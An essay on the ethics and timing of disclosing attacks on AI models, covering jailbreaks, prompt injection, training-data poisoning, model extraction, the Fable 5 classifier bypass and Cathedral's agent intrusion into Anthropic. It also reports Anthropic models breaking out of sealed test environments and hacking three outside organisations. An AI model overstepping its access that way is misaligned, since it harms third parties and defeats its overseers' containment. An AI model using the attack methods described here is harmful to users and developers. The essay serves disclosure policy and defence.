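A researcher can also share the details on request. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) trained a language model to attack three leading chatbots, and it succeeded in 4 of 15 conversations. The prompts that worked are available only to researchers who ask for them. However, the paper names the kinds of pretext that succeeded, and the release includes the attacking model, which can write new prompts. Withholding the original prompts may stop a beginner from copying them, but it won't do much to stop anyone with the hardware to run the model.

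Owiredu-Ashley didn't warn the companies before publishing, because such pretexts were already widely known, but still kept the prompts secret. These two decisions seem inconsistent. If the exact wording would help an attacker, it would probably have helped the companies too.

Transluce's policy has two exceptions that allow it to withhold details. The first applies to material that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as specific details that would help someone make a biological weapon. Transluce may withhold such material from the public and may tell the developer more. The policy mentions open-weight models in particular, because their flaws may be impossible to patch. The second exception lets Transluce keep back some examples so that it can check whether the developer has fixed the underlying problem. If a report listed ten inputs that made a model misbehave, and the developer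 trained the model to refuse those ten, retesting with the same inputs would reveal no problem even if an eleventh still worked.

Withholding makes mistakes harder to find. Carlini could show that Sabre's results were wrong because he had the code its designers used to test it. The MLCommons team reserves its full evidence for auditors and trusted researchers, but the only review of the attack code that it has reported so far was by an MLCommons member organisation. A journal or conference could do better by having a reviewer with no connection to the authors run the withheld attack and report whether it works.

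### An attack on a model that nobody can recall

In a hypothetical case, four thousand small clinics run their own copies of Heron, an open-weight model, to answer messages from patients. Dana, a researcher, finds that a certain kind of message makes Heron ignore its instructions and reveal notes about other patients. Heron's developer can release a new version that resists the attack, but can't change the old copies and doesn't know who has them.

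Both sides can appeal to this. Advocates of openness will point out that only a public announcement can reach the clinics, and advocates of restraint will reply that the old copies will stay vulnerable for years and that Dana can't take back a published method.

Suppose that if Dana publishes everything, 2,500 clinics switch to the new version and attackers hit one in ten of the other 1,500, or 150 clinics. If she tells only the developer, 400 clinics happen to update and 3,600 stay vulnerable. Attackers then hit one in ten of those, or 360, but only if somebody else finds the flaw. On average, telling only the developer does less harm than publishing everything if the chance that somebody else finds the flaw is below about 42 percent (150 divided by 360). Someone impressed by the duplicate bug reports might put the chance at 60 percent and want Dana to publish, while someone who thinks her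 attack took unusual ingenuity might put it at 20 percent and want her to tell only the developer.

She could also announce that Heron leaks patients' notes and that clinics should switch, without explaining how the attack works. Some clinics will ignore a warning they can't check, so suppose 2,000 switch. If somebody then works out the attack, 200 clinics suffer. The warning is better than full publication unless it makes discovery more than 75 percent likely. If the chance of discovery without the warning was 60 percent, the warning is also better than secrecy. If that chance was 20 percent, 72 clinics would suffer on average under secrecy, and the warning is better only if it keeps the chance of discovery below 36 percent.

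Under many assumptions, therefore, Dana has good reason to publish a warning, and the main disagreement is over whether to publish the method as well. Other developers may have made models with the same flaw, and an advocate of openness would want them all to be able to test for it, a benefit the calculation leaves out. Someone guided by Shevlane and Dafoe might prefer to send the method to those developers privately, but would have to accept missing some of them.

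Suppose the same message also gets Heron to answer questions about weapons that it was trained to refuse. Updating the clinics' copies doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can keep an old one. Transluce's exception for dangerous information would let Dana leave out the answers and the exact message. An advocate of openness could reply that attackers can probably already download a version of Heron without safeguards, so they don't need her message. If so, publishing the message adds little danger, but publishing the answers could still help people who would never have looked for such a version.

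### Measuring misuse after publication

I made up the numbers that Dana's decision depends on, but researchers could estimate them. They could set up several hundred decoy clinics with invented patients, all running the old Heron, and record every attack from some months before publication until a year afterwards. The published method could include a harmless quirk, such as an unnecessary phrase. Attackers who copied the paper would often copy the phrase too, while those who had found the flaw themselves would not use it.

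If attacks without the phrase were already arriving before publication, secrecy was protecting very little. If nearly all the attacks came afterwards and contained the phrase, the paper probably caused them. Careful attackers would remove the phrase, so counting the attacks that contain it would miss some copying. A sudden rise in attacks right after publication would help reveal those cases, particularly if attacks on similar flaws that researchers had kept secret did not rise.

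Researchers would also need to know how many clinics protect themselves. They could randomly choose some flaws for which to publish the full method, publish only a warning for other, similar ones, and compare how quickly clinics switch to the safer version. If a warning works almost as well, supporters of publishing the method would have to justify it by its value to other researchers. If hardly any clinics act on a warning they can't check, withholding the method leaves the rest unprotected, and its supporters need to account for that harm. The comparison would need to cover many flaws, because attackers may ignore one and rush to exploit the next.

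This kind of study would work for leaked notes, which are common enough to count, but not for rare disasters. The MLCommons team judged its disclosures by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical outcome. If publishing a method carried a one in a thousand chance each year of helping someone carry out a biological attack, ten years without such an attack would be almost no evidence that publishing it had been safe.

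## Whom to tell first and how long to wait

A researcher who plans to publish an attack can warn somebody first and give them time to act. Carlini decides how long to wait based on how easily the flaw can be patched. The easier the fix, the stronger he thinks the case is for telling the developer and delaying the paper rather than publishing at once.

He calls a flaw patchable if the people who built the system can fix it and the fix stops anyone from exploiting it. If a website lets strangers read its database, the developer can correct the code on the server, and every later visitor is safe without installing anything. A break in AES, a standard cipher, would not be patchable. Engineers could switch to another cipher, but anyone who had saved copies of other people's AES-encrypted files could now read them. A private warning would not help the owners of those files, and more people would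 encrypt data with the broken cipher each day the break stayed secret.

He allows for exceptions. Even when a flaw cannot be patched, he might give the most prominent targets a brief warning, and he would hesitate to publish anything that would get someone killed.

### What decided Carlini's own cases

In the early 2010s Carlini found about a hundred flaws in websites and reported them to the developers, who fixed them. He did not publish most of the flaws even after they were fixed, because nobody would have learned much from another example of a familiar mistake.

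One of the first flaws he found was in the system that Berkeley students used to manage their enrolment. As a first-year student there, he found he could change any other student's enrolment if that student visited a web page he controlled. With a second flaw, in the university's email program, he could have sent a message that made every student who opened it drop out. The mistakes were ordinary, but the people who built the system had left long ago, and nobody who remained could repair it. He kept the flaw out of public view for four years, and thinks his 2024 essay was the first time he mentioned it publicly.

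The rule is hard to apply to this case because the flaw could be patched in theory but was nearly impossible to patch in practice. If he had treated it as unpatchable and published, the result could have been disastrous. He waited because publicity would not have protected anyone. Students at Berkeley could not stop using the system, and no other university was going to adopt something so old. So a researcher also has to ask who could do something useful with the news. A developer might fix the flaw, current users might leave, and prospective users might decide not to start.

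His first research paper covered Chrome browser extensions. More than half of those he studied had serious flaws, which affected millions of users. He told the developers, let them fix those flaws, and then published, because other developers would otherwise keep making the same kind of mistake.

When he turned to machine learning in 2018, he told the designers of the models he attacked what he had found, partly to check his own work for errors, and published without waiting. Almost nobody was using such models, so waiting would have done little to protect anyone.

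Many image models learn from images downloaded from long lists of web addresses, some of which had expired. By 2024, Carlini and his colleagues had shown that an attacker could poison the training data by buying the expired addresses and putting up other images, for what Carlini says is under $100. They told the owners of the lists, who added a check that each downloaded image is the one originally listed. They also warned Wikipedia about a related weakness. Then they published, because no single owner could fix poisoning in general and others needed to know about it.

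Copying part of a ChatGPT model cost a few hundred dollars, by the researcher's account. The flaw was in one feature of OpenAI's service, so OpenAI could fix it by changing that feature, and did so before he published. Another researcher found the flaw independently a week later, which suggests that the paper gave attackers little they would not soon have had. But if OpenAI had needed another month, the second researcher might well have published before the fix was ready.

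He usually publishes at once when he finds a way to recover training data, because a developer cannot recall a model it has already released, and someone else may train one on private records while he waits. He made an exception for ChatGPT and gave OpenAI 90 days, because the weakness was in a service that OpenAI could change. The model presumably still held the memorised text after the fix, which blocked only one way of extracting it.

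Carlini does not wait to disclose that a privacy scheme is broken. Some researchers propose encrypting a dataset so that others can train on it without seeing its contents. Data released this way stays public for good, so a better scheme next year will not help the people in it. A new scheme has no users on the day it appears, so an early warning can prevent nearly all the harm. Carlini reasoned the same way about Glaze.

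When he wrote, he had kept quiet about a flaw in Malaysia's immigration system for some months because he could not find anyone to report it to. He thought the flaw would be easy to fix.

### What waiting costs

The rule can be expressed in numbers, at least for a flaw that somebody can fix. All the values in the following illustration are invented.

A company will have a fix ready on day T. Before then a criminal may find the flaw independently and begin to exploit it in secret. On any day when this has not yet happened, the chance that it starts is about λ. Once it starts, it does one unit of harm a day until the fix arrives. The expected harm from waiting is then

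T − (1 − e^(−λT))/λ

The fraction is the average number of quiet days before exploitation begins, so the formula subtracts the quiet days from the whole period. If the researcher publishes immediately instead, attackers start the same day and the company rushes out a fix in two weeks, so the loss is 14 units.

| Chance per day that secret exploitation starts | Fix on day 30 | Fix on day 45 | Fix on day 60 | Fix on day 90 |
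|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.002 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| λ = 0.02 | 7.4 | 15.3 | 25.1 | 48.3 |

At the lower rate, criminals would take 500 days on average to find the flaw. Waiting 90 days would then do about half as much harm as publishing at once, and waiting is better if the fix takes less than about 123 days. At the higher rate, criminals would take 50 days on average. Waiting 90 days would then do more than three times as much harm as publishing at once, and waiting is better only if the fix takes less than about 43 days.

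Even when rediscovery is likely, a shorter deadline helps only if it brings forward T, the day the fix arrives. A researcher who sets one is therefore assuming that the company can work faster. If the company needs the full 90 days regardless, then at the higher rate, publishing on day 30 leads to 7.4 units of expected harm before publication and 60 more while attackers exploit the public flaw. The total is about 67 units, compared with 48 for waiting until the fix.

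### When no fix is coming

If nobody can fix the flaw, there is no day T, and what matters is how many people are still being newly exposed to it. In a second example, hospitals use a broken scheme to encrypt medical scans before releasing them for research. The scans of 10,000 patients are already public, and hospitals add another 100 patients a day.

Waiting 90 days before publishing would expose another 9,000 patients and repair nothing, so the real alternative to publishing now is never to publish. After three years of silence, 119,500 patients would be exposed, and all of them would be harmed if somebody else broke the scheme. Publishing now would limit the harm to the first 10,000 patients if it persuaded every hospital to stop using the scheme. In that case, publishing is the better choice if the chance that somebody else breaks the scheme is above about 8 percent (10,000 divided by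 119,500).

That figure depends heavily on how many hospitals stop using the scheme. If half of them keep using it, publication leads to harm for 64,750 patients, and silence is better unless somebody else is at least 54 percent likely to break the scheme. If none of them can stop, as was roughly the case at Berkeley, publication is never better than silence.

Both sums hold λ constant, although more people look for a flaw once they hear a rumour of it, and every additional person who receives a confidential report could leak it. They weight all harm equally, although a leaked medical scan is very different from a leaked shopping list. They also leave out what other developers learn from a paper, which was Carlini's reason for publishing several attacks that somebody had already fixed. Finally, they assume that anyone who finds the flaw again is a criminal, but it may be another researcher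 whose report puts more pressure on the company.

### Current waiting periods

Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days after telling a developer about a security vulnerability in a public system. It will wait longer if both sides agree and the developer is making an honest effort to fix the problem.

Transluce counts a behaviour as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious actors could use it to do concrete harm in the near term, and a specific, feasible fix exists. Most problems with what a model says, such as flattery, manipulation or hate speech, count as behavioural flaws instead. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer, and considers whether the developer is likely to fix the problem during the waiting period. If nobody knows how to stop a chatbot from flattering people, waiting 60 days to publish leaves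 users uninformed without helping the developer fix the problem.

Transluce puts universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, on the security side because they are so serious. They fit its third condition less well, because a developer can often block a particular jailbreak but nobody knows how to make a model resist all of them. Under Carlini's rule, a researcher could announce immediately that the safeguards fail, but withhold the working prompt until the developer has blocked it.

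The largest recent change concerns ordinary software. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 2026) shortens the company's waiting period from 90 days to 30 for the more serious bugs and 45 for the rest. The new periods apply to reports made from January 1, 2027. If a maintainer does not answer, Anthropic will aim to turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. If criminals are already exploiting a bug, it waits seven days, as before. Microsoft and CERT favoured the same 30 and 45 days, respectively, in 2001.

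Anthropic's reason is essentially a rise in λ. It reports that different people are finding the same bugs more often as models improve, and it no longer expects a bug to stay private for months. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate has doubled or risen tenfold, and in the illustration above the conclusion depends on which it is. The company also hasn't kept strictly to its old deadline. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) notes that it is still holding back some serious bugs it reported more than 90 days ago, and is now giving their maintainers another 30 days.

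This policy covers bugs that Anthropic's models find in other people's code, not attacks on models. Its reasoning about rediscovery probably applies to attacks too, since AI tools can search for jailbreaks as well as bugs. Its reasoning about faster repair is much less certain to apply. Anthropic can often attach a patch to a bug report because a model can write one, but nobody can do that for a jailbreak. The developer has to retrain the model or build a filter, then check that ordinary users can still get their work done. The policy makes an exception for software that is hard to update and for flaws that require a change to a shared technical standard. Flaws in models often resemble these cases more than they resemble coding mistakes.

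If others start rediscovering flaws faster but developers don't fix them any faster, researchers who attack models will face the worst case in the table, and a shorter disclosure deadline alone will not solve the problem.

### Getting a report to someone who can use it

A waiting period is useful only if the report reaches the right people. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that many researchers never report the flaws they find in AI systems, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. They summarise a 2025 proposal by 34 authors that calls for a standard form for reporting flaws, steps by developers such as protecting good-faith researchers and paying bounties, and a coordination centre.

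On the form, the finder names the system, gives the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies it violates. If the flaw is in the model's output, the finder should also state how often the bad output appears. Frequency matters more here than for ordinary software. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, give the example of a spam filter. Everybody expects a filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is nearly useless, and even thousands of them may require only an update to the training data. But a simple method for getting any message past the filter is worth reporting.

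The coordination centre would receive these reports and pass them to everyone who could help, including companies that supply training data, developers, and sites that host models. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' chatbots would send one report instead of five. The proposal's supporters acknowledge that reporting flaws shared by several systems is risky before there is a fix. The companies will finish their fixes at different times, and a leak from one that has finished could expose the customers of those that haven't. The centre would also hold a large collection of working attacks, which would make it worth breaking into. These risks are reasons to run the centre carefully, and perhaps to send each company only what it needs, but they don't seem to justify telling only one of the five companies.

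Cattell and colleagues address a different problem, which is that finders and developers often disagree about whether something is a flaw. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope, so developers would have to state these in some detail. An independent panel would settle disputes, and the scope would expand to include common uses that the developer had not foreseen. They also want automatic checks of whether a report can be reproduced, so that the finder would still have evidence if the developer later changed the model.

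Two reports about hidden reasoning, made within months of each other in 2026, show that much can depend on what a report demonstrates. Leading chatbots work through a problem in text that the customer is not meant to see. The companies send this text, encrypted, to the customer's computer, which returns it with the next request. In May a researcher named Green told the companies that these encrypted blocks worked outside the conversation they came from. By Green's account, the companies did not acknowledge any security implications.

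In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) built on this to show what an attacker could do with it. Programmers often post logs of their sessions online without knowing what the encrypted parts contain. The team decoded encrypted blocks from public logs and recovered 182 passwords, keys and other credentials, along with 367 pieces of personal information. It deleted the secrets after counting them. Before publishing, the team sent full technical details to the model companies and told Microsoft and Hugging Face, which could help warn or protect the people who had posted the logs. All the model companies acknowledged the report, and afterwards the team could no longer carry out the attacks.

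The second report may not have caused the change, since the companies may have been planning it since May. Still, a list of recovered passwords is harder to dismiss than a design weakness. The case for waiting was also stronger than with Carlini's broken privacy schemes. In both cases the data was already public and nobody could recall every copy, but here only the companies' own models could decode the blocks. A change on the companies' side therefore protected even old logs, except from anyone who had already decoded them.

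Some reports get no useful response. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) describes getting no meaningful feedback from Anthropic's reporting address and no reply from Google, while OpenAI engaged with the same findings within days.

### The Fable 5 jailbreak

In June 2026, the finder of a weakness in a model's safeguards told both the developer and the US government, and the model was offline by the following night.

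Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. It shared an underlying model with Mythos 5, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. Fable 5 was for everyone and had additional safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a way past these safeguards.

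*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about its finding. Then, on June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. This account comes from unnamed people familiar with Amazon. Fortune (2026) had reported a few days earlier that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative or at the White House's request. If the White House had requested the test, reporting the result to officials was part of the task, not a way of bypassing Anthropic.

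Accounts of June 12 differ. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. At least five other companies had also called officials.

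The Commerce Department then imposed export controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the two models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic complied but disagreed. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The company said that no developer could release a new model if every such finding led to a recall. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that none of this would have happened if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

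Fable 5 had been public for two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent, so Anthropic had had little time to read the report by the standards of any waiting period in use. Even the seven days that Anthropic allows for software bugs under active attack would not have passed.

The controls lasted until June 30. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also tested weaker models on the tasks in Amazon's report, and many of them found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Access returned on July 1, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly confirmed that the government had relaxed the controls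 (Bove, 2026).

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The best outside check comes from Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure to whom Anthropic had privately shown the report. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that when Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems, the researchers asked it to fix the code, then did several steps by hand to turn the answers into scripts that tested the fixes. She thought any defender would make the same requests. In her view, nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and any attempt would make the model worse at defence.

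Anthropic blocked the technique in under three weeks, while the government waited, so the flaw looks patchable on Carlini's definition. But if Moussouris is right, there was nothing to patch, and the new classifier mainly hindered people repairing their own software. She later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". Carlini's rule depends on everyone agreeing what the flaw is. Applying Transluce's definition at least involves asking whether there is one, and the Amazon finding might well not have met that definition, since experts did not agree that the behaviour was undesirable or that it would help an attacker.

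The government's position makes more sense if officials were worried more about the safeguards than about these particular bugs. Mythos-level hacking was supposed to be out of the public's reach. If a simple change of wording got past the classifiers for a small task, an official could reasonably wonder whether something similar would work for a large one. Anthropic answered that thousands of hours of testing had turned up no universal jailbreak. That is reassuring, though hundreds of millions of users could try far more than that testing covered.

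A government can have a good claim to hear about a flaw early. If an attack threatened banks, somebody would have to warn them, and the developer might not know whom to call. But a government can also remove a product from the market, and Amazon's report reached officials before anyone had agreed on how serious the flaw was. Researchers who saw what followed might hesitate to tell officials about the next flaw, and companies might become more careful about whom they invite to test their models.

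Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, and has opened a channel for researchers to submit them. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to score how severe a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria: how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many different harmful tasks it works for, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily someone could come across it. In the worked example, the first two would affect the harm done each day and the last would affect λ.

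The Amazon technique would probably score low for what it added, if Anthropic's tests are right, and high for how easily somebody could come across it, because programmers routinely ask models to fix code. A common scale would have given Anthropic and the government something more specific to argue about on June 12, but it would not have settled who was right. A company will also be tempted to give jailbreaks of its own product low scores. An independent panel like the one Cattell and colleagues proposed could do the scoring instead, if it could decide within days.

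## Which systems may be attacked, and with whose permission

A researcher who follows every rule about disclosure may still have been wrong to attack the system. The system's owner can consent to an attack, but not on behalf of everyone whose data or safety depends on the system. The easiest targets to justify are those that put almost nobody else at risk.

### Models on the researcher's own machine

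Someone who downloads an open-weight model and attacks it on their own computer needs almost no one's permission. The licence may restrict some uses, but the attack doesn't affect other people's accounts or slow down anyone else's service. Most attacks on image classifiers were done this way.

The people whose writing ended up in the training data are still at some risk. If a researcher gets the model to produce a woman's home address, she hasn't agreed to that, and there is usually no practical way to ask her beforehand. An ethics board could waive the requirement for her consent if the researcher keeps the risk minimal by checking the address against public web pages instead of contacting her, deleting it afterwards, and publishing only the number of addresses extracted.

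Tests of AI agents can also affect systems outside the test environment. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs for signs that its models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed off. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the company found three incidents in which models had broken into outside organisations, the earliest in April. A researcher testing an agent therefore has to check that its network connection is actually cut, a precaution that was unnecessary with a digit classifier.

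### A public model reached through a paid account

A chatbot's developer owns the computers it runs on, so permission has to come from the developer, normally through the terms of service. Bystanders are fairly safe, because a jailbreak usually affects only the conversation it is typed into. Most of the potential harm comes from what the researcher does with the answers, and a paper on jailbreaks doesn't need to print the bomb instructions that a model gave.

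Often the researcher doesn't need to ask for bomb instructions. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to pick a lock, when it would normally refuse, may show the same weakness. This doesn't always work, because companies protect some subjects much better than others, as the AI Security Institute found with biological misuse.

Copying a model through its public service mainly harms the company that runs it, and the company can consent to that harm. Carlini got OpenAI's permission before he extracted part of its models. But OpenAI can't consent to the recovery of training data on behalf of the people whose letters its models have memorised.

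### Live products and other people's data

A researcher might suspect that a company's email assistant would forward a customer's whole inbox if a stranger hid instructions to do so in a message. This attack, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in something it reads, is called prompt injection. Even if the company permits the test, its customers haven't agreed to have their mail forwarded.

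To avoid reading other people's mail, a researcher usually opens two accounts, fills one with invented letters and attacks it from the other. She can repeat the attack 100 times to estimate its success rate to within about ten percentage points. A successful attack also shows that it can cross from one customer to another.

Poisoning is harder to test this way, because a poisoned model may misbehave for everyone who uses it. Researchers can show that expired web addresses are a risk by buying one and counting how many programs request its images, without serving any altered ones. They can use a closed track to test stickers that confuse a self-driving car.

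Researchers can't always avoid real data. Panfilov and colleagues could have used their own logs to show that the encrypted blocks were readable, but they needed public logs to show that strangers had been posting passwords without knowing it. Decoding only a tenth of those logs would have exposed fewer people's secrets to the team and might have made the point equally well, but the sites hosting the logs would have learned less about whom to warn.

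### Cathedral and Anthropic

A company's internal systems hold employee records and trade secrets, and outsiders ordinarily have no reason to access them. A researcher therefore needs explicit permission to attack them. Many companies give it through bounty programmes, with rules about what people may test and how.

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes the test as part of Anthropic's authorised disclosure programme. By Cathedral's account, the agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in, through ordinary business software made by other companies. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral said this should be a wake-up call for every company in America,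 and that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic account records. It said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. It also said that Cathedral had already spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Chowdhary reports that Anthropic accused the start-up of exaggerating the danger to national security. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Anthropic also accused it of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

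Cathedral had reasons to want attention. It sells AI security tools, and four former members of the Department of Government Efficiency had founded it only months earlier. One of them, Gavin Kliger, had reportedly been involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But the flaws seem to have been real. The Washington Post showed the draft report to Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition. He thought the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, the Chinese news site Phoenix reported (凤凰网, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统*, 2026).

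Neither side has published the logs needed to tell who is right about the rules. If Cathedral did leave some activity out, the omission matters because a company that finds an unexplained login needs to know whether it came from the researcher or a criminal, and a full list of what the researcher did is the quickest way to find out.

"Absolute minimum" is also hard to judge without the logs. One salary record, or even a list of file names, would probably have shown that the agents could access the salaries. An agent can copy thousands of records before anyone checks, so its operator has to set the limit before starting it.

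Even if Cathedral followed every rule, Anthropic could give only part of the permission needed. The vulnerable software came from other companies and presumably served other customers, and nobody had asked the employees whose salary data was involved. An employer can reasonably give testers access to personnel files, as it does auditors, but it owes its employees strict rules about what the testers may open and keep.

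### What the law allows

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids obtaining information from a computer by accessing it without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. It also forbids deliberately damaging a computer by sending it code or commands. Anyone who suffers a loss from a violation can sue.

*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) examines how the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to attacks on models. At the time, federal appeals courts disagreed about what it meant to exceed authorized access. Four held that using a system for an improper purpose could be enough, which usually meant breaking an agreement or terms of service. Three others, including those covering California and New York, required the person to have bypassed a technical barrier.

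In one hypothetical case, a researcher had a paid account on an image-recognition service whose terms forbade reverse engineering. Fooling the classifier with an altered picture was unlikely to be illegal anywhere, because it broke none of the terms, got past no barrier and damaged nothing. Copying the model by sending it many pictures and recording the answers was probably legal in California. In Texas, where a broader reading of the law applied, a court might have found the copying illegal because it broke the terms.

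Siva Kumar and colleagues expected the Supreme Court to choose the narrower reading, and it did in June 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The court held that he had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason was improper. In a footnote, it left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can. A researcher who breaks a chatbot's terms therefore still runs some risk, though much less than in 2020.

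In May 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It defined this as testing solely to find or fix a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make the kind of system tested safer. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it. It also may not cover people who look for problems other than security flaws, such as racial bias in a hiring model.

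The Digital Millennium Copyright Act also forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, and one of them covers good-faith security research. In October 2024 the Librarian rejected another for research on bias and other untrustworthy behaviour in AI models. The Copyright Office had advised against it, partly because the obstacles researchers described came mostly from companies' control over their own services, which a copyright exemption would not change. The exemptions from that round run until October 2027.

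In Europe, legal protection for researchers depends on the country. Since 2023 Belgium has let people test systems without the owner's permission if they do no more than necessary and promptly report what they find. Portugal adopted a similar rule in December 2025. It also requires researchers to delete, within ten days of the flaw being fixed, any data they obtained. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 had no such defence that month, but the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at adding one.

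American states have begun to regulate the most advanced models. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for researchers, examined ten bills in seven states. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills create no offences for researchers, but they also lack a safe harbour for good-faith, authorised security research that uses an advanced model as a tool.

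The bills would require large developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks, typically ones causing more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. No authorised test comes close to that. But a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk has one more reason to make its model refuse anything that looks like hacking, including requests from people testing a system with the owner's permission. Disclose.io describes this danger as an inference.

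Connecticut's law is better in this respect, because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond what was authorised. An authorised test is therefore not a cyberattack, although the law doesn't forbid a developer to treat it as one. These bills also matter to people who attack models, who increasingly use one model to attack another, as Owiredu-Ashley did. The bills don't affect whether someone may attack the developer's own model, which still depends mostly on the developer's terms.

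### What companies' policies allow

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how AI companies treat people who report flaws. They took 264 companies from the market analyst Gartner's product lists and searched bounty platforms, company websites and search engines for each one's policy on such reports. They found 168 policies, some of which were only a contact address. They found no reporting channel for the other 96 companies (36 percent).

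Only 48 companies (18 percent) mentioned AI flaws, and seven of these refused to accept any. The following table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some common types.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 |
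| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern is fairly clear. Companies want reports of attacks that expose customers' data or copy the company's model, and are much less interested in prompts that make the model produce harmful output. Google said this was because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI argued that such problems can't be fixed directly and don't suit a bounty programme, though it accepted unpaid reports of them through a separate channel.

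These are decent reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but weaker reasons to refuse reports of them. Harmful content, bias and misinformation made up 41 percent of the incidents in a public database of AI failures, yet only 5 percent of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The database relies on news coverage, which probably favours such incidents, but the gap is very large. Anthropic, by contrast, has extended its bounty programme to attacks on its safeguards.

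Someone who tests a flaw that a bounty programme excludes may get neither money nor protection. The exclusion doesn't necessarily forbid the testing, but safe harbours normally protect only people who follow the policy. Some form of safe harbour appeared in 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI and 18 percent of the rest. Counting the companies with no policy, roughly one company in five offered a safe harbour.

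Piao and colleagues point out that a company may fix a type of flaw that its policy doesn't mention, as the developer of the programming tool Cursor did with a prompt injection flaw. They also couldn't see private bounty programmes. More than 15 companies changed what they wrote about AI in their policies in the first eight months of 2025, so some of these figures are probably out of date.

Researchers also need permission from more than one company to attack some products. Many applications run on a model that another company supplies, and the application's maker can't authorise an attack on that model. A researcher who doesn't know whose model it is may not know whom to ask. Piao and colleagues want application makers either to forward reports to the supplier or to tell researchers whose model they use.

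### When a company refuses

Longpre and Appel argue that companies' terms of service discourage useful research. Many forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which on a broad reading could cover almost any systematic test. They want companies to publish rules for testing and promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke those rules. Otherwise a company can decide who examines its product, and it has an obvious reason to prefer researchers who won't publish embarrassing findings.

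Companies also have reasons to limit attacks on their systems. A company can't tell from its server logs whether 500 jailbreak attempts came from a researcher or a criminal, at least until the researcher reports them. Careless tests can slow down a service or expose customers' data. A competitor could also copy a model and claim it was research.

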